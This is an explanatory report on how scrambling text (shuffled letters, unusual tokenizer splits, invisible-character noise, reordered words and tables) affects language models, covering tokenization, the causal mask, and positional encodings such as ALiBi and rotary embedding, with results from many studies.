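# How rearranging text affects language models: letters, word order, vertical writing, tables and grids

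## How a language model takes in text, and what it means to rearrange it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write replies by picking one entry, appending it to the text and computing again. People lay text out in columns, tables and vertical signs, misspell words, and paste documents in any order, but the model receives all of it as a single sequence of symbols. Researchers have scrambled that sequence in many ways to find out which rearrangements have little effect on a model's answers and which ruin them.

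Order is part of the mathematics from the start. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the unit of text at position $t$, $T$ is the number of units, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of each unit depends only on the units before it. A model with this structure is called autoregressive.

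### From a page to a line of tokens

Before text reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single characters or line breaks. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual algorithms give common words a token each and split rarer ones, so one tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s". The model uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand values learned in training, so with most tokenizers it never receives the letters themselves.

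Line breaks go through the same process. Take a grid of nine words:

```
cat dog hen
oak elm ash
red tan blue
```

*Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) sets out the splitting rule of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. A space joins the word after it. A line break stands alone, unless it follows punctuation, in which case it sticks to the punctuation. The grid therefore becomes eleven pieces in a row (a dot marks a space, an arrow a line break):

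```
cat | ·dog | ·hen | ⏎ | oak | ·elm | ·ash | ⏎ | red | ·tan | ·blue
```

Short common words normally stay whole, so this grid is about eleven tokens. Nothing in the sequence shows that "oak" is underneath "cat". Line breaks still separate the rows, but a reader can recover the columns only by counting along each row.

Serialization means writing a two-dimensional object as one sequence, either row by row (row-major order) or column by column (column-major order). Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* that flattening keeps every entry but leaves relations such as "same column" implicit. A smaller effect of reordering is that it changes which words have a space before them. In column-major order the grid begins "cat oak red", so "oak" now has a space before it and "dog", at the start of the second line, no longer does. Under GPT-4o's rule, each is now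 a different piece of text from its row-major version, although a person would see the same nine words. A tokenizer that turned line breaks into spaces would lose the row boundaries too, and Altıntaş and colleagues list whitespace among the things tokenizers handle differently.

Models can still recover some of the layout. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal vectors of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as it read prose wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. Although the model received only token numbers, its vectors tracked the number of characters since the last line break, and by the third line it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. Fixed-width text is common in training data, so tracking line length helps a model predict it. Whether models can also track columns has to be tested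 separately.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model also needs to know where each token stands. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind the models in this report, and had to add position explicitly, because attention without a mask computes the same weighted sums whatever order its inputs come in. (Rotary position embedding, the usual method now, rotates vectors by angles that depend on position.)

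The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms every position separately. Anything a model computes about the relation between two words has to go through attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The model multiplies the tokens' current vectors by three learned matrices to make three tables, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each with one row per token. A row of $Q$ is a token's query, which the model matches against other tokens' keys, the rows of $K$. A row of $V$ is the content that a token passes on when the match is good. The product $QK^{\top}$ (the $\top$ turns rows into columns) holds one score for every pair of tokens. Each query or key has $d_k$ entries. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores, and *From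 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the weights from concentrating on a single token early in training.

$M$ is the causal mask. It adds zero to a score when the key belongs to the query's own token or an earlier one, and minus infinity when the key belongs to a later one. The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by the row's total, which gives nonnegative weights that sum to one. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get no weight.

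Suppose the second token of a text scores 2 against the first token and 0 against itself. Its weights are $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 0.88$ and $0.12$, so the result is 88% the first token's content and 12% the second's. Changing the third token would not change this result.

The layer adds this result to the token's old vector. The path that carries the old vector past the layer is called a residual connection, and it lets the vector retain information about the token itself as the layers add context. After the final layer, the model scores the last position's vector against a vector for each vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

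### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

*Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) separates a language model's processing into two phases. The "prefill" phase evaluates all positions of the prompt together, and the "decode" phase then adds one token per pass. People often explain odd behaviour in these models by saying that they generate text token by token, but that describes only the output.

Although the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel during prefill, the mask still applies, so the vector for the tenth token contains nothing about the eleventh. The last token can attend to the entire prompt, and generation starts from its vector, as *IntroLM* (2026) describes. The answer can therefore draw on every part of the prompt. However, the vectors for the early tokens were computed at every layer without the later context, and the last token can use only what those vectors contain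 about the early part of the prompt.

The ordinary mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, does limit how well a model reads, but lifting it within the prompt can also reduce accuracy. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (Katz, Ringel and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned seven open models on 170,000 reasoning questions, once with the ordinary mask and once with two-way attention inside the prompt. All seven had higher average accuracy with two-way attention: 85.8% against 84.0% for Llama-3-8B, and 84.1% against 78.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. However, four of the seven did worse on HellaSwag, a test of completing short narratives. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which trained a model to plan chemical syntheses, found that lifting the mask reduced accuracy overall. With one type of prompt, the model's ten best guesses included the known route 42.5% of the time under the ordinary mask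 and 29.4% with the prompt unmasked.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, examined the same constraint by changing only the prompt. They sent each prompt twice in a row, so that every token in the second copy could attend to the full question. They tested seven commercial models in early 2025, with instructions not to reason first. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so length was not the cause. The gains were bigger when the answer options came before the question, which is where the mask should hurt most. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the advantage mostly disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties.

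"Token-by-token generation" thus covers several possible causes of sensitivity to order, and they call for different tests:

- The tokenizer may cut rearranged text into different tokens before the model computes anything.
- The causal mask keeps later parts of the prompt out of the vectors for earlier parts.
- Positional encoding changes how strongly two tokens interact when the distance between them changes.
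- Training on ordinary text teaches the model to expect ordinary order.
- Writing one token at a time turns an early mistake into context for everything after it.

The last of these could easily explain an error halfway through a long table that the model has to copy out, but it can hardly explain a wrong one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question.

### What can move, and whether the meaning survives

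Experiments on rearranged text move different things, and the results are hard to interpret without asking first whether the right answer should have changed.

| What moves | Example | Does the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters within a word | "langauge" for "language" | Usually, unless the result is another word ("trail", "trial") |
| Words within a sentence | "man bites dog" for "dog bites man" | Often not |
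| Sentences or passages within a prompt | Product reviews in a new order | Yes for independent items, no for a story or a recipe |
| Words written down the page | One word per line | Yes, if the reader knows to go downward |
| Rows or columns of a table | A price list sorted by name | Yes, if labels move with their entries and the order carried no information |
| A whole table, transposed | Products across the top, not down the side | Yes for a labelled table; a bare matrix usually becomes a different matrix |

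Reversing the words in "Dog bites man" makes the sentence describe a different event. A model that ignored order completely would treat both versions alike and get one of them wrong, so total indifference to order is a bad goal. A model's answer should change when rearranging the text changes the right answer, and stay the same otherwise. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) surveys many cases of harmful sensitivity, where seemingly innocuous changes of wording, order or formatting shift scores. A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the meaning has changed, and a robustness test that only counts unchanged answers will record that failure as a success.

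Word shuffles also vary in degree. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) uses three kinds, which are shuffling every word, shuffling only the content words while words like "the" and "of" stay in place, and swapping a word with one that depends on it grammatically. It tests mBERT and XLM-R, which attend in both directions, so its findings do not directly apply to models with a causal mask.

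### What the tests measure

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Perplexity needs no questions, only text:

$$\mathrm{PP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Perplexity is hard to interpret for shuffled text because scrambled English is improbable, and a good model should give it a low probability. Part of any rise in perplexity is therefore correct behaviour. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, warn that perplexity may not reflect performance on actual tasks, and they measured both. When they shuffled half the tokens over short distances, a small Llama model's accuracy on questions about research papers fell only modestly, from 42.5% to 37.4%.

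In other experiments, the model has to restore the original order. A scrambled sentence may have several correct solutions ("she left yesterday", "yesterday she left"). Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one accepted order. They gave twelve models all 23 wrong orders of each expression. Without written reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% exactly. They often explained the meaning well in the same reply that got the order wrong, so that reply would pass a test of meaning but fail a test of order. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20% to 62% with written reasoning, so its low score was partly due to the prompt.

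That is one reason to interpret a fall in accuracy carefully. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 work on benchmarks, borrows the psychologists' term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One study gave GPT-3.5 a memory test in which the subject says whether the current item matches the one two or three steps back, and took the poor scores as evidence of a limit on working memory. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) later tested a range of open models and traced the poor performance at least partly to the models misunderstanding the task or losing track of it. A model that fails on a vertical sentence may likewise have missed the instruction to read downward.

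Scoring rules can exaggerate a decline too. Lo and colleagues fine-tuned a text model to transpose matrices, swapping rows and columns, and counted an answer as correct only if every entry was right. Accuracy fell from 92.7% on 12×12 matrices to 0.8% on 20×20 ones, but the model could still have been placing nearly every number in the larger matrices correctly. A 20×20 matrix has 400 entries. If errors were independent across entries, 0.8% of matrices fully correct would mean about 98.8% of entries correct, because $0.988^{400}\approx 0.008$. That figure is only a rough guide, since the errors formed spatial patterns.

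## Rearranged letters: what happens to tokens and words

Swapping two letters in a word can replace every token the model receives for it, because most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build such a tokenizer. They split a large body of text into bytes (one per character in English), join the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeat. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same joins in the same order.

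Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned only four joins. Here is what they do to "apple" and to a scrambled version:

```
join         apple          apepl
(start)      a p p l e      a p e p l
p + l        a p pl e       a p e pl
pl + e       a p ple        a p e pl
a + p        ap ple         ap e pl
ap + ple     apple          ap e pl
```

"Apple" ends up as one token. In "apepl" the "e" no longer follows "pl", so "ple" never forms and the last join has nothing to work on, which leaves three tokens. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, give the same split as an example of what real tokenizers may do. Spacing the word out as "a p p l e" gives five tokens, because each space attaches to the letter after it and joins do not cross from one spaced piece to the next. (Line breaks also keep letters apart when a word runs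 down the page.)

The token numbers for "ap", "e" and "pl" are unrelated to the number for "apple". One stray letter can be enough to split a word into different tokens. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg".

A scrambled word therefore reaches the model in unfamiliar tokens and with its letters in the wrong order. Researchers who run an open model directly can separate these two problems by bypassing its tokenizer and supplying "apple" as five single-letter tokens in the correct order.

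### Unfamiliar pieces, correct spelling

Zhuo and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. With every character as its own token, the score of Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Cutting each word once at a random point and tokenizing the two pieces separately lowered scores even less. Qwen3-30B scored 93.5% that way, compared with 94.1% normally and 91.4% with single characters.

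Zheng and colleagues had found much the same on 20 benchmarks, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When text was split into single characters, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. The models rank in the same order on normal text. The unusual tokens improved scores on a few tasks. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters in a word, presumably because separate characters show the spelling that a whole-word token hides.

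These results are for English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that tolerance varied substantially between languages, models and tasks, and that stronger models were not necessarily more tolerant.

It is odd that any of this works, because a tokenizer always splits the same word the same way and the models had hardly ever seen other splits. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two small tests. The model could identify words that were split unusually, repeating them correctly about 90% of the time. But it could not distinguish an unusual split from a typo. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually, it did little better than chance.

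That confusion has different effects before and after a model learns to follow instructions. A base model, trained only to continue text, produced replies like "I aam glade tio hear" when its prompt was split into single characters. Text with typos usually continues with more typos, so this is a reasonable continuation if the prompt looks full of them. Instruction-tuned models replied in normal English. Zheng and colleagues traced the difference to fine-tuning on example conversations, particularly to the template that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. When they fine-tuned a small model without the template, common English words made up 7% of its output, compared with 79% when they included it. Garbled output from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it failed to recognise the words in its prompt.

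### How the layers rebuild a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model internally recovers a word that has been split into pieces. They took words that are normally one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. They used the last piece because the causal mask prevents earlier pieces from attending to the whole word. In Llama2-7B, the closest match was the original word for more than 80% of words by layer 15. When the researchers instead deleted, inserted or swapped a letter, the figure was about 40%.

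In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified which parts of the network join the pieces of a split word. They used pairs of split words in which the model rebuilds one well and the other badly. Llama2-7B, for example, rebuilds "poor" from "po" and "or" but largely fails to rebuild "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so any difference at that position must come from the piece before it. The researchers ran the model on both words, copied the output of one early attention step from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and let the second run finish. Across such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the word from the other run.

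The next test used pairs with the same beginning, such as "folder" and "food", each cut after "fo". Copying the attention output now closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward step in the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines it with the information already there. The same pattern appeared in twelve models from eight families.

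Their work also shows that where a word is cut can matter as much as how many pieces it is cut into. When "advanced" was cut into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next words as for the intact word. When it was cut into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the word vectors they rebuild from letters. The researchers gave three models text split into single characters, then removed only the recovered word's component from the vectors at its letters. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from an early layer onward, but changed little when they started in a late layer. Accuracy also fell when they stopped a word's letters from attending to one another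 in early layers, and the models recovered fewer words. This is good evidence that the models use the rebuilt words to answer.

Their recovery score is less useful for explaining why some models cope better than others. On one set of science questions, at most 54% of the words became recoverable in Qwen2.5-7B and 70% in Llama-3.2-3B, yet Qwen's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points and Llama's by 35.8. The score counts a word only when it is among the five closest vocabulary entries at some position, so it may miss words that a model represents in another way. Yang and colleagues report that early recovery is associated with robustness within a model family, but they could not attribute the differences between families to any single design feature.

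### Letters in the wrong order

In the version of their work revised for the ICML conference in 2026, Zhuo and colleagues shuffled all the letters, including the first and last, in English words of three letters or more. They left numbers unchanged. For example, the opening of one problem, "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber", became "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". The table compares this shuffling with splitting words into single characters. The Qwen models answered without a separate reasoning phase.

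| Model | Normal text | Single characters, correct order | Every eligible word shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | not tested | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | not tested | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | not tested | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 14.0% |
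| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 0.8% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost four points on text that most people would give up trying to read. For the models with both results, shuffling letters lowered scores far more than splitting words into single letters. Qwen3-30B lost 2.7 points when words were split and more than 53 when the letters were also shuffled, so unfamiliar tokens account for only a small part of the drop.

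Reasoning at length before answering did not reliably help. With 70% of the words shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 88.2% with its reasoning mode on and 76.0% with it off. With every word shuffled, it scored 58.0% with reasoning on and 71.6% with it off.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested longer prompts by putting an irrelevant story about an arcade game in front of each problem. They write that accuracy under shuffling held up or improved, which matches their numbers for partly shuffled text. But with every word shuffled, their table shows Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropping from 40.7% to about 1% with even the shortest story. The 1% may be an error, because the same table contains what looks like a misprint: 3.5% for one unscrambled condition, where the neighbouring values are about 93%. If the 1% is correct, tolerance of fully shuffled text is much more fragile than the main results suggest.

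Changing letters lowered scores more than moving them. In another test, each affected word had one letter deleted, one replaced by a similar-looking or neighbouring letter, two swapped, and a random one added. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 74.8% when 30% of words were changed this way, compared with 91.9% when the same share was shuffled. It scored 16.0% when all words were changed. A shuffled word still contains all its letters, which in English are usually enough to identify it. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) searched the British National Corpus for words that become indistinguishable if the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". Sperduti found relatively few and argues that they tend to occur in contexts different enough to tell them apart.

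GSM8K scores may somewhat overstate how well the models handle scrambled text. Scrambling the letters leaves the numbers intact, and the problems have been public since 2021, so a model could recognise some of them from a few legible words. It would be interesting to repeat the test on new problems.

### Noise between the letters

Letters can also be separated without changing their order. Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible Unicode characters after every visible one. The text still looks normal to a person, but every word is broken into single letters with noise in between. With one invisible character after each letter, Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, DeepSeek-Reasoner fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B dropped to 10.0%. With three, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 70.6%.

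When the researchers replaced the invisible characters with a visible "A", Qwen3-30B scored 3.2% with one "A" after each letter and, unexpectedly, did better with two. This happened because the tokenizer often merged the "A" with the letter next to it into a single token. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, the effect disappeared. A model can apparently handle a word split into several tokens much better than tokens that mix the word's letters with other characters.

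A person could clean up such text by rule, skipping the noise and copying the remaining letters one at a time. Zhuo and colleagues expected the models to do this in their written reasoning, but found that they did not. When a model wrote out a clean version of the problem, it had already identified the words before writing them. It wrote "the" as one token instead of building it from "t", "h" and "e", even after an example spelled out entirely in single characters.

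Three other observations fit this account:

- In Qwen3-14B, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) gave most of their weight to the ordinary characters and little to the noise.
- The similarity between the model's internal vectors for clean and noisy text fell as the text grew longer. A rule for deleting noise would work equally well at any length.
- In one comparison, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when every inserted character was the same and 2.2% when they came from a set of 256. The rule "skip anything invisible" would handle both.

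Zhuo and colleagues call this implicit denoising, meaning the layers filter out the noise as they process the text, without the model writing out any steps. The evidence is mostly indirect, because a map of attention weights shows where a head gathers information but not whether the answer depends on that information. Yang and colleagues test dependence directly through interventions, but on other models and on text without noise.

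### Does it help to rewrite the text first?

Models often wrote out a clean copy of the problem without being asked. Qwen3-30B did so in 67% of its replies when the text had one invisible character per letter, but only a third of those copies were accurate. It solved 93% of the problems after an accurate copy, 28% after a faulty one, and 33% with no copy. The same model sorted the replies into these categories, so they may contain some errors. These figures alone do not show that copying helps, because a model that has understood a problem is more likely both to copy it correctly and to solve it.

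Instructions give better evidence. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before answering raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. But the model also learned from the instruction that the text was full of invisible, meaningless characters, which could have helped even without a rewrite.

For shuffled letters, the researchers tried telling the model to rewrite the problem and telling it not to, and the effect was smaller. With the letters shuffled in half the words, Qwen3-30B scored 60.5% by default, 64.6% when told to rewrite and 56.6% when told not to. With the letters shuffled in every word, both instructions reduced accuracy, to about 35%. Rewriting seems to help when the text is moderately damaged, but not when the model can barely decipher it and the copy is likely to be wrong.

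Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and code and did not trace the denoising to particular components or to anything in training. They suggest, but did not test, that rotary position embedding helps with shuffled words because it treats letters a few places apart as close together. Rotary embedding cannot explain the gap between DeepSeek-Reasoner and Llama-3.1-70B, since both use it. Comparisons between model families are also weaker because the Llama models received their instructions in English and the others in Chinese.

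### Word form or context?

People can often guess a garbled word from the rest of the sentence. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, asked whether models do the same or rely on the letters. To measure how much of a word's meaning a model had recovered, they defined a semantic reconstruction score for each layer $L$:

$$\mathrm{SemRecScore}^{(L)}=\frac{x_o^{(L)}\cdot x_s^{(L)}}{\lVert x_o^{(L)}\rVert\,\lVert x_s^{(L)}\rVert}$$

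Here $x_o^{(L)}$ is the vector for the original word, which is a single token, and $x_s^{(L)}$ is the vector at the last token of the scrambled word. The formula is the cosine of the angle between these vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles.

The researchers scrambled a share of a word's inner letters, from none to all in five steps, and kept the first and last letters fixed. At the halfway step, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also varied the share of the surrounding words that they kept, again in five steps, and replaced each removed word with an underscore. This gave 25 conditions. They tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, on 7,556 passages from a reading-comprehension dataset.

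The score was close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of a word's inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the 70B model, the score for heavily scrambled words declined in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may come to treat such a word as a different word. The amount of context barely affected the score, even for the most heavily scrambled words, though the score dropped slightly when no context remained.

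Attention followed the same pattern. The more scrambled a word was, the more weight its last piece gave to the word's own pieces, and in the 3B model this held even when the context was removed. Certain heads accounted for much of this attention at every level of scrambling. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on word form and that this changes little, while people rely more on context when the form is hard to make out.

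Two features of the design make context look less useful than it may be. First, the score uses the vector at the scrambled word, and the causal mask prevents later words from affecting that vector. Removing the words that follow therefore cannot change the score, which guarantees some of the overlap between the curves. Second, the test words had at least ten letters. Hardly any word but "relationship" fits the letters of "relatinioshp", whereas a reader needs the sentence to decide between "form" and "from". Removing all context had almost no effect, which shows that these models can recover long words from their letters alone, but not whether they use context for short, ambiguous words.

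The researchers checked their score against the model's predictions. When two versions of a word were scrambled by very different amounts, the version with the lower score almost always changed the predicted continuation more. This is reassuring, but any measure that falls as scrambling increases would pass the same test. The researchers note that they tested only Llama models, only English and only one type of scrambling.

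### How people read scrambled words

The best-known claim about human readers, that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place, comes from an internet meme citing Cambridge research that never happened. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), 30 students read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. About 40% of the words had letters swapped, as in "The boy cuold not slove the probelm". The students read normal text at 255 words a minute, slowing to 227 with inner letters swapped, 189 with swaps at the ends of words and 163 with swaps at the beginnings. They answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said they had not understood a few words.

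These changes were mild compared with the full shuffles that Zhuo and colleagues used, so the two sets of results do not show that models generally read scrambled text better than people do. Stollznow points out in *Sramcbled wrods* that the meme is also unusually easy to read. Many of its short words are intact, the changes to longer ones are often small, and the passage is predictable. A line of Shakespeare scrambled as "Salhal I cmorape tehe to a srmmeus day" is much harder, although it is a slightly unfair example because "Salhal" contains an extra letter.

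Both people and models have more trouble with replaced letters than with moved ones. Rayner and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones doubled reading time, and replacing them with dissimilar ones tripled it. They conclude that readers cannot rely on context alone and need a word's letters. The contrast that Wei and colleagues draw between people and models is therefore one of degree.

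People can also go back and reread. In normal text, 15.0% of the students' eye fixations were returns to earlier text, and this rose to 21.5% when the beginnings of words were scrambled. A model with a causal mask cannot revise its vectors for an early word after reading later ones. But when it writes out a clean copy of the problem, it can attend to the whole original as it produces each word.

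## How attention uses position, and why small shifts do little harm

Moving a token can change a model's output only if some step in the model depends on the token's position. Attention with no mask or positional encoding does not depend on position. For "bites" in "dog bites man", it adds up one weighted term each from "dog", "bites" and "man", and the terms are the same in "man bites dog". The feed-forward step cannot recover the order either, so the model in effect receives an unordered collection of words in which repeats count.

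Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained a model to fill in missing words, with attention in both directions and no positional encoding. Its perplexity was 147, compared with 4 for the same design with learned positions.

### Learned positions and distance penalties

The most direct way to encode position is to learn one vector for each position and add it to the vector of the token there. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) did this. A token that moves from position 40 to position 50 gets a different position vector, and nothing in the design requires the two vectors to be similar. Press, Smith and Lewis point out in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) that a model trained on 1,024 positions has no vector for position 1,025.

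They proposed attention with linear biases, or ALiBi, which has no position vectors and subtracts a penalty from each attention score:

$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j-m(i-j)$$

Here $i$ is the position of the query's token, $j$ is the position of the key's token, and $m$ is a fixed number that differs between heads, so the same move affects some heads much more than others. With eight heads, $m$ runs from 1/2 down to 1/256, halving each time. If a token moves ten places further back, its score in the head with $m = 1/2$ falls by 5, which divides its weight relative to the other tokens by about 148. In the head with $m = 1/256$, its score falls by 0.04 and its relative weight drops by only 4%.

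ALiBi's penalty depends only on the distance between tokens, so it is defined for inputs of any length. A 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model trained on 1,024-token inputs did as well on 2,048-token inputs as a model trained on inputs of that length with sinusoidal positions (fixed wave patterns added to the token vectors).

### Rotary position embedding

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding (RoPE), which the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use. RoPE also makes attention scores depend on distance, but through rotation.

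The method splits each query and key into pairs of components and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat plane. Take one such pair. The query's arrow has length $a$ and points at angle $\alpha$, and the key's arrow has length $b$ and points at angle $\beta$. RoPE turns the query's arrow by $i\theta$ and the key's by $j\theta$, where $\theta$ is the pair's fixed speed in radians per token. (A full turn is about 6.28 radians.) The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

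$$ab\cos\big((\alpha+i\theta)-(\beta+j\theta)\big)=ab\cos\big(\alpha-\beta+(i-j)\theta\big)$$

The positions now appear only as the difference $i-j$. The full score, before the usual scaling, adds up all the pairs:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{r} a_r b_r\cos\big(\varphi_r+(i-j)\,\theta_r\big)$$

Here $r$ numbers the pairs and $\varphi_r$ is the angle between the two arrows before they turn. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

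Suppose a token's key arrow and the query's arrow both have length 1 and point in the same direction, and the token then moves ten places.

| | Fast pair (1 radian per token) | Slow pair (0.001 radians per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rotation | 10 radians (573°) | 0.01 radians (0.57°) |
| Contribution before the move | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution after the move | −0.84 | 0.99995 |
| Largest possible change from any starting angle | 1.92 | 0.01 |

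The fast pair goes from full agreement to strong disagreement. Even a move of one place would cut its contribution to 0.54. The slow pair hardly changes, so the effect of a small shift depends on which pairs a head relies on.

RoPE also leaves the value vectors unrotated, so a small move changes how much weight a token gets in a layer but does not directly change the content it passes on.

Absolute position still affects these models a little. *RoFormer*'s formula uses only the distances between tokens, but *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces the effect to the causal mask and the residual connections. Under the mask, later tokens divide their attention among more tokens, and the first token can attend only to itself. The residual connections then carry the resulting differences to later layers.

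### Which pairs do models use?

Su and colleagues listed as one of RoPE's advantages that tokens influence each other less as they get farther apart. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues argue in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that this is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. Attention scores do fade with distance if every entry of the query and key is 1, but if the entries are random, the average score is zero at every distance. The paper also proves that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance.

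They then measured how long the arrows were in each pair in Gemma 7B, an open Google model, because length limits how much a pair can add to a score. In every layer, the slow pairs had by far the longest arrows on average. So most of what determines a typical score in this model barely changes when a token moves a few places. This is the best available explanation for why small shifts do little harm.

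Fast pairs matter in some heads, mostly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using them. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever those tokens are. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found the same link between fast pairs and previous-token heads in a Llama model.

One head in Gemma uses both fast and slow pairs. When the previous token is an apostrophe, as in "I'm", the head attends to it; otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues think that fast pairs detect the previous position and a slow pair lets the head attend to the start marker from anywhere. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) likewise attributes some heads' ability to retrieve related text from far away to the slow pairs, whose contribution changes smoothly with distance.

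However, even a pair turning at only 1/10,000 radians per token completes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens, so a match of meaning could fail just because the tokens are far apart. The developers of Llama 3 lowered the slowest speed to roughly 1/500,000 radians per token. Barbero and colleagues tried keeping the slowest quarter of the pairs from rotating, a variant they call p-RoPE. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, this improved perplexity slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44. With no rotation in any pair, it was 4.86.

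### Models with no positional encoding

That last model was worse, but it still worked. Haviv and colleagues had found the same with next-token models of 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity was 13.10 with no positional encoding, 13.05 with learned positions, 12.93 with sinusoidal positions and 12.51 with ALiBi. Removing the encoding barely affected the next-token models because they have a causal mask, whereas it had ruined the team's two-way model.

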